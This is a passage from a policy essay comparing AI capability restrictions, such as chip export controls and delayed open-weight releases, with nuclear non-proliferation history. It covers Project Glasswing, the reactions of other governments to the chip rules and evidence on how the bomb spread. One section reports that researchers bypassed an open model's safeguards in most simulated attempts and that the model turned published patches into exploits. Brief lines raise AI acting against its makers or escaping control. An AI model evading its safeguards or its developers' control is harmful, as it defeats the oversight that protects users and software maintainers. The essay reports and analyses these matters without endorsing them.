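One reply is that cheap older models may not matter if defenders always have a newer model than attackers. Toner thinks staying ahead will work in some cases. But someone has to use the newer model, and a hospital with unpatched software gains nothing from a better model in a laboratory.

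### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this time people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building the best models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Her suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

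Companies and governments can lengthen the buffer either by delaying the wide release of an ability or by forecasting it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner supports both, including keeping the newest models private for a while. She also thinks chip controls can help limit how many developers can build the largest clusters, though they can't stop someone who wants only eight chips.

A buffer exists only while the leading company holds back its weights, and any competitor that catches up can end it by publishing its own. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban customers or withdraw the model. A government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary but cannot undo a release, which is a reason to delay release when the danger is uncertain.

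Toner says her strategy might fail, because several dangers could arrive within a few years or a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful about AI that acts against its makers' wishes, because societies have long experience with people misusing powerful tools but none with machines smarter than people.

### How restriction could make society more fragile

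The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restriction even as a way to reduce danger. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI, like electricity or the internet, will change society gradually through ordinary institutions. They want policy to aim at resilience, meaning a system's ability to absorb a shock and keep working.

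If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in every product that uses that model. Computer worms spread similarly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on restriction also has few other defenses if someone steals a model's weights or a rival learns to train its own model. Researchers outside the permitted companies would lack the access they need to study the models' safety.

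Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but many requests are dangerous only in context. A marketer and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email. Stricter refusals would therefore block honest users, including people looking for flaws in their own software, while a determined attacker could train or obtain another model. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, for example in email filters and browsers, and at the companies that sell materials for making pathogens.

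One precedent for this view is automatic tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years and can be downloaded by anyone. Defenders adopted them widely and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that earlier transitions were painful. At one point 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

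The fragility argument is strongest against licensing schemes that would leave one or two model developers. It applies less to chip controls on China, which do not reduce the number of American developers. It also supports having several competing suppliers, which a government can have without letting everyone download every model. Resilience can also fail in the same way as restriction if the defences are not ready when the shock comes.

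### Intrusive enforcement and concentrated power

To hold back a fixed capability forever, a government would have to keep tightening its controls as the capability got cheaper. It might start with chip licences, then require approval for every new model, ban open weights and inspect what people do with rented computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan call the existing chip controls "a modest intervention", but they want supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They are most suspicious of measures that act on predicted harm, burden people who have done nothing wrong and bypass the legislature.

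The comparison with uranium is misleading. Inspectors can watch enrichment plants and reactors without watching the households that use the electricity. But AI chips are themselves general-purpose machines, and there is no known way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping all other uses private. Whoever ran a strict worldwide system of chip controls would have great power over research and business, and might keep that power after the danger had passed. If a government used that power to make itself impossible to remove, the harm could last as long as the disaster the system was meant to prevent.

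Kapoor and Narayanan point to encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread made them safer. A tool equally good at breaking encryption would have tested the argument better. Liberty can also suffer when prevention fails. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that bombings after the invention of dynamite led the US government to expand surveillance. Today's policy is also far from the system they fear, since the November 2026 rule on remote access covers data centres but not home users. A government could accept a modest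 delay without adopting stricter controls, though a weaker control also delays the spread less.

### Ding's argument that wide use matters more than being first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions the value of one country's head start over another. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology makes a country powerful when firms throughout its economy learn to use it, which usually takes decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States had a large supply of trained engineers, which helped it spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and become the leading economy. A century later, Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips, while American companies put computers to wider use.

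The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the chip controls, uses Ding's work to argue that the controls protect the wrong thing. It doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war, and says the debate has moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay it. AI Frontiers makes the related argument that even a crude, old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its quality improves.

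Ding's history is a good reason to invest in training and adoption, but it does not settle the argument over chips. Companies need chips to use AI as well as to invent it, so a shortage could also slow the spread of AI through a rival's economy. The history is also about economic growth, and an attacker does not need to wait for a whole economy to reorganise, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Past technologies also did not improve themselves. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

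### How long the buffer lasts and how fast defenders move

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner accepts some delay, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that limiting access may help in the short run. Toner also reports that many supporters of non-proliferation, when she presses them, say they want open releases a year or two later and more time for defenders. The two sides mainly disagree about how long to delay release and how much time defenders need.

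If defenders can prepare before the ability spreads, further restriction adds little. If they need longer, society is exposed until they finish, and each extra month of delay in the spread removes a month of exposure. If there is no good defence, only continued restriction reduces the danger.

For hacking, T is only the four to seven months that AISI measured. Barry gives a similar figure for a newer open model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Software suppliers customarily get 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it. If a supplier used all 90 days, its customers would have one to four months of that buffer left to install the repair.

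D varies much more. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines within days. In 2020 the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from the publication of the virus's genome to first approval, and most of the world waited longer. A society cannot start adapting to an engineered pandemic after the first attack, so screening, stockpiles and monitoring have to be in place beforehand.

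Preparation also needs a government that can organise it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at this. They want to improve ordinary policymaking. A supporter of restriction can answer that a single agency can start controlling chips now, while nobody knows when policymaking will improve. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a country that relies on restriction and neglects its defences will suffer more when the restriction fails.

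### Project Glasswing: defenders with a head start

A large test of the buffer began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic thought its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at attacking software for general release, so it gave early access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that these partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

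Companies with paid security staff could act on what they found. But much of the internet depends on open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers had to deal with a flood of reports. They took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's figures for May, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives those for November. Both sets of figures cover flaws of every severity.

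| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of repaired flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some of these flaws are minor, and Anthropic notes that repairs take a long time to appear in the count. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, citing 217 repairs out of 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to maintainers. As Cornelißen points out, 217 is also only the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the 629 in the table covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not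 they replied to Anthropic. Neither figure includes flaws that partners repaired in their own products. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is more convincing about the burden on volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being security flaws.

In October Anthropic opened the programme to more defenders. Experts thought fixing the bugs was still the bottleneck, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

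By then the head start was over, because the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had released GLM-5.3 in August. This open-weight model had hacking skills comparable to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report using simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but they also say that the model can help defenders.

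Repairing a flaw promptly can still put users at risk, because the published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use Mozilla's published repairs to attack Firefox before users received the update, for about $1,000 of computing power. Mozilla had been one of the most successful organizations at using early access, so finding and repairing flaws quickly is not enough if updates reach users slowly.

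The feared disaster has not happened so far. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. Some people gave the name "Black October" to the run of critical flaws that followed in widely used software, including the programming language PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may understate the expensive changes software companies now face.

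VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. The number may be low because early warning protected people or because attackers never wanted those particular flaws, and it excludes attacks that nobody has noticed.

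## The objection of the countries that are shut out

Most people who argue about how far to restrict a technology live in countries that already have it. Governments that want to buy it often complain instead that those countries keep the technology themselves, decide who else may have it, and justify this on safety grounds. A buyer can agree that a technology is dangerous and still object that nobody asked its opinion, that the sellers trust themselves with the same technology, and that honest customers face restrictions because of what others might do.

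### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree not to acquire nuclear weapons under Article II and accept safeguards on their nuclear material under Article III. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". All members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, with due consideration for developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

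The dispute arises because Article IV doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing. Many developing countries argue that a fuel-making plant under inspection is a peaceful use, so a supplier that refuses to sell one to a member in good standing is discriminating. Suppliers answer that members must exercise the right in keeping with their promise not to build weapons, and that a right to develop something does not oblige anyone to sell it. The suppliers' reading of the text is sound, but a right to build a plant is of little use to a country that cannot build one alone if everyone able to help has agreed not to.

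The suppliers' group, which began with private meetings in London, made that agreement without asking the buyers. The buyers saw it as a change to the treaty that they had never accepted. They had agreed to inspections in exchange for nuclear trade, and now suppliers could refuse to sell to them anyway. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has complained for decades of "undue restrictions" on nuclear exports. Indonesia usually speaks for the bloc on disarmament.

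The suppliers had a good reason for the change. A treaty member with its own enrichment plant could legally come close to building a bomb, then withdraw on three months' notice. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Buyers had reasons to distrust an offer of fuel in place of a plant to make it. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but a 1978 American law required inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear plants, and the supply stopped. France eventually took over the supply. Iran lent $1 billion to Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, and acquired a share in it. After Iran's 1979 revolution, Iran and France disputed the uranium contract, and Iran never received the uranium. Iran later hid enrichment work from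 inspectors, so this history doesn't prove its good faith, but it helps explain why fuel contracts alone don't reassure some buyers.

### "Nuclear apartheid" and the exemption for India

India argued most forcefully that the treaty was unfair. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, which in India's view let the five keep their weapons for ever. Three years later, after India's nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in *Foreign Affairs*, asking why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. Brazil had objected earlier for similar reasons. In the early 1970s its ambassador in Washington, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, described the treaty as part of an attempt to freeze the world's distribution of power, and Brazil did not join until 1998.

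The word "apartheid" overstates the case. Countries chose to join the treaty, and South Africa itself dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991. But the cut-off date has no moral basis, because it separates countries by whether they had tested a bomb by then rather than by whether they could be trusted with one.

In 2008 India gained access to civilian nuclear trade, a benefit that the treaty's non-nuclear members had supposedly earned by giving up the bomb. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had required buyers other than the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty to accept inspections of all their nuclear plants. On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group's 45 members exempted India from this rule, although several, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had serious doubts. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, but promised to separate its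 civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not pass on enrichment or reprocessing technology.

Supporters of the exemption for India could say that India had been careful with its technology and that some inspections were better than none. Pakistan, whose chief centrifuge scientist had sold designs abroad, asked for the same exemption and did not get it. Yet the United States also wanted India as a counterweight to China, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed because of India's 1974 test. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had kept their promises could reasonably conclude that a powerful friend of the United States could get better terms by refusing to sign it.

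### Three tiers of chip buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied a similar ranking to chip policy. Its top tier consisted of 18 US partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Most of the world was in the middle tier, which was subject to quotas.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, was in the middle tier and protested. The rule therefore divided the EU's single market. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They were asking for a better place in the ranking and did not dispute that the United States could rank its customers.

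The Trump administration dropped the tiers and made separate deals. In November 2025 it authorised a company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. The Diffusion Rule had placed both countries in the middle tier. A country's access now depended more on its relations with the White House than on a published quota.

### Five governments respond to the November rule

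A year later the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, Wen (2026) writes that South-East Asia appealed to investors partly because its professed neutrality let American chips meet Chinese demand there. The new rule made that neutrality much harder to maintain.

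Singapore's government replied within hours. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, consulting affected companies and asking American officials about "trusted access for Singapore companies", and that Singapore did not condone firms that used their connection with it to get around other countries' laws. The United States was penalising Singapore for weak enforcement, but Singapore's Home Affairs ministry says that American investigators did little to help the country's own inquiry into server sales, despite repeated requests (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

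Malaysia had more money at stake. It attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". But he objected to the accusation behind it, saying that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally and that "we cannot simply accuse". AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) notes that Malaysia was itself investigating the local unit of Megaspeed. Johari's objection addresses only part of the American case, because Chinese companies can rent computing power without any chips being re-exported.

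Thai officials played down the rule's effect. The commerce ministry stressed that the rule required case-by-case licences and was not a ban, and that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States, as the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports. But the rule also covers American-designed chips made in Taiwan, so that figure does not capture Thailand's full exposure. The ministry still wanted talks on the criteria and exemptions. Thailand's investment board expected no effect because the country's main digital investors are American (Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026)), and the central bank made a similar forecast (Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026)).

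The conditional exemption for American cloud companies reassures the investment board, but it also gives others a reason to complain. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that it could give those companies an advantage over other operators in Thailand, and Garekar describes a two-tier market in Singapore. American officials can say that American companies are easier for them to supervise. But Ford took care to deny any commercial motive when he restricted fuel-making plants in 1976, and a commercial motive is harder to deny when the exemption favours American companies.

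Indonesia's position is the least clear of the five. Brazil's government said it was assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Brazil's most immediate problem was a public research supercomputer costing about R$1 billion. The tender in effect limits the suppliers to Nvidia and AMD, so the purchase now needs an American licence. A French manufacturer could not avoid the rule, because its machines use American designs.

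Unnamed Brazilian officials told Folha that it made no sense to treat a government as a suspected smuggler (*Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval*, 2026). American officials will consider how well Brazil enforces export controls and whether selling its government an AI supercomputer fits American foreign policy. Bjorn Beam, a consultant whom Folha interviewed, expects Washington to approve the sale but ask for concessions. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, stresses that the rule lets Washington allow or refuse sales by its own security criteria and is not an embargo.

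The chip rule also came during a wider dispute, in which Brazil was asking the World Trade Organization to examine American tariffs. *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil* (Galão, 2026) describes this separate complaint alongside the chip restrictions. A Brazilian official could easily suspect that a licensing decision would depend on something other than the risk of diversion.

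None of the five governments is known to have refused to comply. They want American chips, and the United States has warned that it may impose broader trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Their mild language is therefore weak evidence that they think the rule is fair.

### China's position

China objects to the controls in principle. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. The wording is close to that of Article IV, but no treaty gives it legal force.

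In June 2026, China's commerce ministry called American chip measures "discriminatory" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)). The United States announced the remote-access rule on 16 November. The next day, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern trade between other countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)).

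The commerce ministry made a more specific threat the same day, saying that China would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", though it also called for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). All three reports come from state media, so they are good evidence of the official line but not of what Beijing will do. Xi and Trump were due to meet within days, so the threat may have been partly a bargaining move (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). It was still credible, because in August China had answered earlier restrictions with tighter export controls on drones, among other measures (China Daily, *China hits back at US with countermeasures*, 2026).

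China's own record weakens its standing to argue for equal access. It is one of the five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, and it has opposed India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, arguing that India has not signed the treaty. In October 2025 it also claimed the power to license some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The measure, which China then suspended for a year, closely copied the American rule on foreign-made chips. None of this weakens the complaint of a Malaysian company that has done nothing wrong.

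### Unequal but still safer

A restriction can be unequal and still leave the excluded countries better off. Suppose a country gains g in security and prestige from its own bomb and loses h for every other country that has one. Of n countries able to build a bomb, five already have it. Under the unequal arrangement, an outsider loses 5h. If everyone builds the bomb, it gains g but loses (n − 1)h. The outsider is better off with inequality if

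g < (n − 6)h

If 25 countries could build a bomb and the NPT let only five keep one, a country that was shut out would still gain as long as it valued having its own bomb less than it valued 19 other countries going without. Sweden, which had worked towards a bomb, signed the treaty in 1968. A country with neighbours like Sweden's could reasonably prefer a world where few countries had the weapon, even if those few did not deserve the privilege.

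Fairness matters in practice, by the same sums. If everyone else keeps the bargain, an outsider that builds a bomb alone still gains g, so the holders must offer it something worth at least that much or threaten it with an equal loss. Threats are hard to carry out against many countries at once. In Coe and Vaynman's account of the NPT, the superpowers could coerce a few states only because most complied willingly, which depends on most members finding the bargain acceptable.

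The nuclear powers offered a lot in return. Japan and West Germany agreed not to build nuclear weapons while under American protection. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and a South Korean-led group built it four reactors that can supply about a quarter of its electricity. For countries that fear losing their fuel supply, the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan.

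Other promises have fared worse. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances in 1994 that Russia and others would respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. The five nuclear powers have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but none has given them all up.

### What the chip controls offer in return

Most countries give up less under the chip controls than under the NPT, since a Thai company can still buy chips with a licence and no country has to renounce making them, but these countries also get less in return.

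| | Nuclear bargain | Chip controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Say in the rules | Members sign a treaty and review it, but buyers have no vote among the suppliers | The United States decides, after or before inviting comments |
| Civilian benefit | Reactors and fuel, under inspection | Chips under licence, or computing power rented from exempt American firms |
| Protection against a cut-off | Supply contracts and a fuel bank | No guarantee of continued supply |
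| Security | American or Soviet protection for many allies | No guarantee linked to the controls |
| Duties of the holders | To negotiate towards disarmament | No limit on their own AI |
| Way to prove good conduct | International inspections | Evidence that satisfies American officials |

The Diffusion Rule came closer to a bargain than the rule that replaced it. A middle-tier country knew its quota and could double it by agreeing to match American security standards and export controls. Small orders did not count towards the quota. Countries that cooperate now are less certain to be rewarded. Singapore, unlike Brazil, joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025, but was put on the list of five less than a year later.

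Access to AI services is the best thing the United States can offer these countries. A hospital in Johor does not need to own a chip to use an AI model, just as a city does not need an enrichment plant to have electricity. But a cloud provider can close an account in a day, and its customers cannot stockpile computing power the way a power company can store years of reactor fuel. A government that worries about American pressure will therefore value rented computing power less, and local companies that hoped to run data centres get nothing from the exchange.

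The excluded countries also have less reason to think the restriction protects them. A bomb in any new country could have drawn Sweden into a nuclear war. It is much less obvious that Malaysia becomes safer when a Chinese company cannot rent chips in Johor, particularly if American companies can use as many as they like. American officials could argue that the rule helps protect these countries from terrorism or from AI that escapes control, but they have justified it mainly as a way to limit China's access to American technology.

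Buyers who dislike the terms can also turn to other suppliers. When the November rule came out, Brazil's government already had an agreement with Huawei that included technology transfer. On 3 December, Machado da Costa (2026) reported in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* that Serpro, the state company that runs much of the government's computing, had finished testing Huawei's AI equipment and was negotiating to install it.

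## Did withholding nuclear technology slow the spread of the bomb?

A buyer refused by one supplier may still get the equipment from another or make it itself. The nuclear trade provides the longest record of how often this happens, because suppliers have restricted it for half a century and scholars have tried to measure the results.

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The suppliers' restrictions came at the wrong time to explain the difference.

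### Why the early forecasts were too high

Kennedy relied on a less alarming study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to Carl Robichaud's 2023 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, McNamara listed eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973, which would have brought the total to 12: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. The Pentagon also expected some countries to hold back because of the cost, the lack of a military need or moral pressure (Knox and Squassoni, 2021).

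By the end of 1973, only China and Israel from McNamara's list had the bomb, bringing the number of nuclear states to six. The main suppliers had not yet agreed to withhold fuel-making plants, so Kennedy's forecast had failed before those controls began.

Sweden, Japan and West Germany could have built a bomb but chose not to. Many forecasters had assumed that any country able to build one would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country with the ability had yet resisted the temptation.

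A later forecast allows a fairer comparison. In 1975, a year after India's nuclear test, the CIA listed ten countries that might build nuclear weapons. Since then only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. The spread was clearly slower than the CIA feared, but that alone does not show why.

### Fewer new nuclear states after 1974

Gheorghe attributes the slowdown in proliferation to the suppliers' cartel. By her count, seven countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, and two between 1975 and 1990. The net number of nuclear-armed countries did not change from 1991 to 2014, because North Korea acquired the bomb and South Africa gave it up.

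The contrast is weaker than it looks because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb before Atoms for Peace opened the nuclear market in December 1953. Four other countries acquired it in the 21 years from 1954 to 1974. The last column of the table shows how many more would have followed if that rate had continued.

| Period | Years | Countries that acquired the bomb | Expected at the 1954–74 rate |
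|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–74 | 21 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 1975–90 | 16 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 1991–2014 | 24 | 1 | 4.6 |

In the cartel's first 16 years, the difference is one country, which could easily be chance. The difference is larger after 1991, but by then the United States had no rival superpower and could apply every kind of pressure more freely.

Fewer countries were trying to get the bomb, too. In the data from Miller (2017), *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, no new country started seeking one between 2001 and 2009. Gheorghe deliberately does not examine why countries want nuclear weapons, so we cannot tell from her totals whether a government failed to buy the technology or had lost interest.

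Her case histories are better evidence. South Korea never got the French reprocessing plant it wanted and never built a bomb, though France's withdrawal was only one of several pressures on it.

Coe and Vaynman go further and infer from their model that the whole non-proliferation regime substantially reduced the spread of the bomb. In the model, more countries would build bombs if the superpowers stopped punishing them for it. The regime in the model includes threats and inspections as well as limits on sales, so they could be right about it even if withholding fuel-making plants contributed little.

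### What happened to countries that received help

Another way to test the controls is to compare countries that received sensitive nuclear help with countries that did not, as Kroenig did in *Importing the Bomb*, using yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. His hazard model estimated how much each factor changed the chance that a country without the bomb would acquire it in a given year. After allowing for differences in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and government, he found that sensitive help raised that chance by 711%, to about eight times its level without such help.

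The 711% figure rests on few cases. Of the twelve recipients, only China, Israel and Pakistan had the bomb by 2000, and North Korea followed in 2006. France gave Israel a weapon design, and China gave one to Pakistan. Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt received help only with fuel-making plants, all from Western European suppliers, and none of them built a bomb. The figure therefore seems to reflect mainly governments deliberately arming other governments, which an agreement among commercial sellers would not have prevented.

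Selection also biases the comparison, because suppliers and buyers do not choose each other at random. In a hypothetical case where fuel-making plants make no difference, ten determined countries might each have a 60% chance of building a bomb, and ten half-hearted ones a 10% chance each. If friendly governments help only the determined countries, the help will appear to multiply the risk by six. If suppliers instead refuse countries they suspect and sell only to the half-hearted ones, the same help will appear to make a bomb much less likely.

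Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching recipients with similar countries that had received no help, and the estimated effect rose to more than 1,200%. But he could match countries only on measurable traits, such as income and rivalries, and how badly a government wants a bomb is hard to measure. When he looked only at the 18 countries with weapons programmes, the estimated effect fell to 338%, which is still large but suggests that part of the original figure reflected the recipients' determination.

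Domestic industry mattered even more in his results. Countries above a threshold of steel production and electricity capacity were about 30 times as likely to acquire the bomb as similar countries below it. Suppliers can refuse to sell a reprocessing plant but can do little to stop a country from industrialising.

### Civilian reactors and the bomb

Kroenig's measure leaves out ordinary civilian help, which Fuhrmann (2009) studied in *Spreading Temptation* using his collection of civilian nuclear agreements. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. If he is right, suppliers that withheld only fuel-making plants left open another route to a bomb.

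But an agreement may lead to very little. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power and never started building a power station. The causation could also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign.

Miller looked at power reactors instead, from 1954 to 2000. In an average year, 0.17% of countries with a working reactor started a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% of countries without one. When he counted reactors under construction, the result reversed, to 0.51% of countries with a reactor and 0.20% of those without. Once he allowed for wealth and industry, he found no clear link between reactors and weapons programmes.

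These percentages come from very few events. The 0.17% represents a single country, Argentina, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. Reactors probably also look safer than they are, because suppliers are more willing to sell them to countries they trust. Still, 28 countries had nuclear power programmes and never pursued a bomb, which makes it unlikely that reactors usually lead to weapons.

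Miller thinks reactors are fairly safe to sell, partly because outsiders watch the buyers and can punish them, but he does not conclude that suppliers should sell everything. When he wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government that started a weapons programme risked losing its fuel. By withholding enrichment plants, suppliers kept their customers dependent, which made the threat of sanctions stronger.

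That leverage depends on who is selling. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) reports that the United States had supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors started since 2000, while Russia and China had supplied 19. When the United States negotiated a nuclear agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it wanted a binding promise not to enrich uranium. Japan and Russia were willing to sell on easier terms, and the Americans settled for a non-binding statement.

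### Countries that built their own centrifuges

The strongest evidence against relying on controls comes from the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. The American wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes an article by the physicist R. Scott Kemp, who wrote that such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

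Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every country could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. He studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Fourteen countries had succeeded with few skilled people and little equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation*. Kemp thinks most developing countries could now match those resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, while suppliers were tightening their rules.

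Kemp's sample contains only countries that started a centrifuge programme, and a government is more likely to start one if it expects to succeed. Several of them, including Italy and Sweden, were advanced industrial economies. Kemp says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not manage the research, and that controls made their difficulties worse. He also thinks controls still hold back more advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb.

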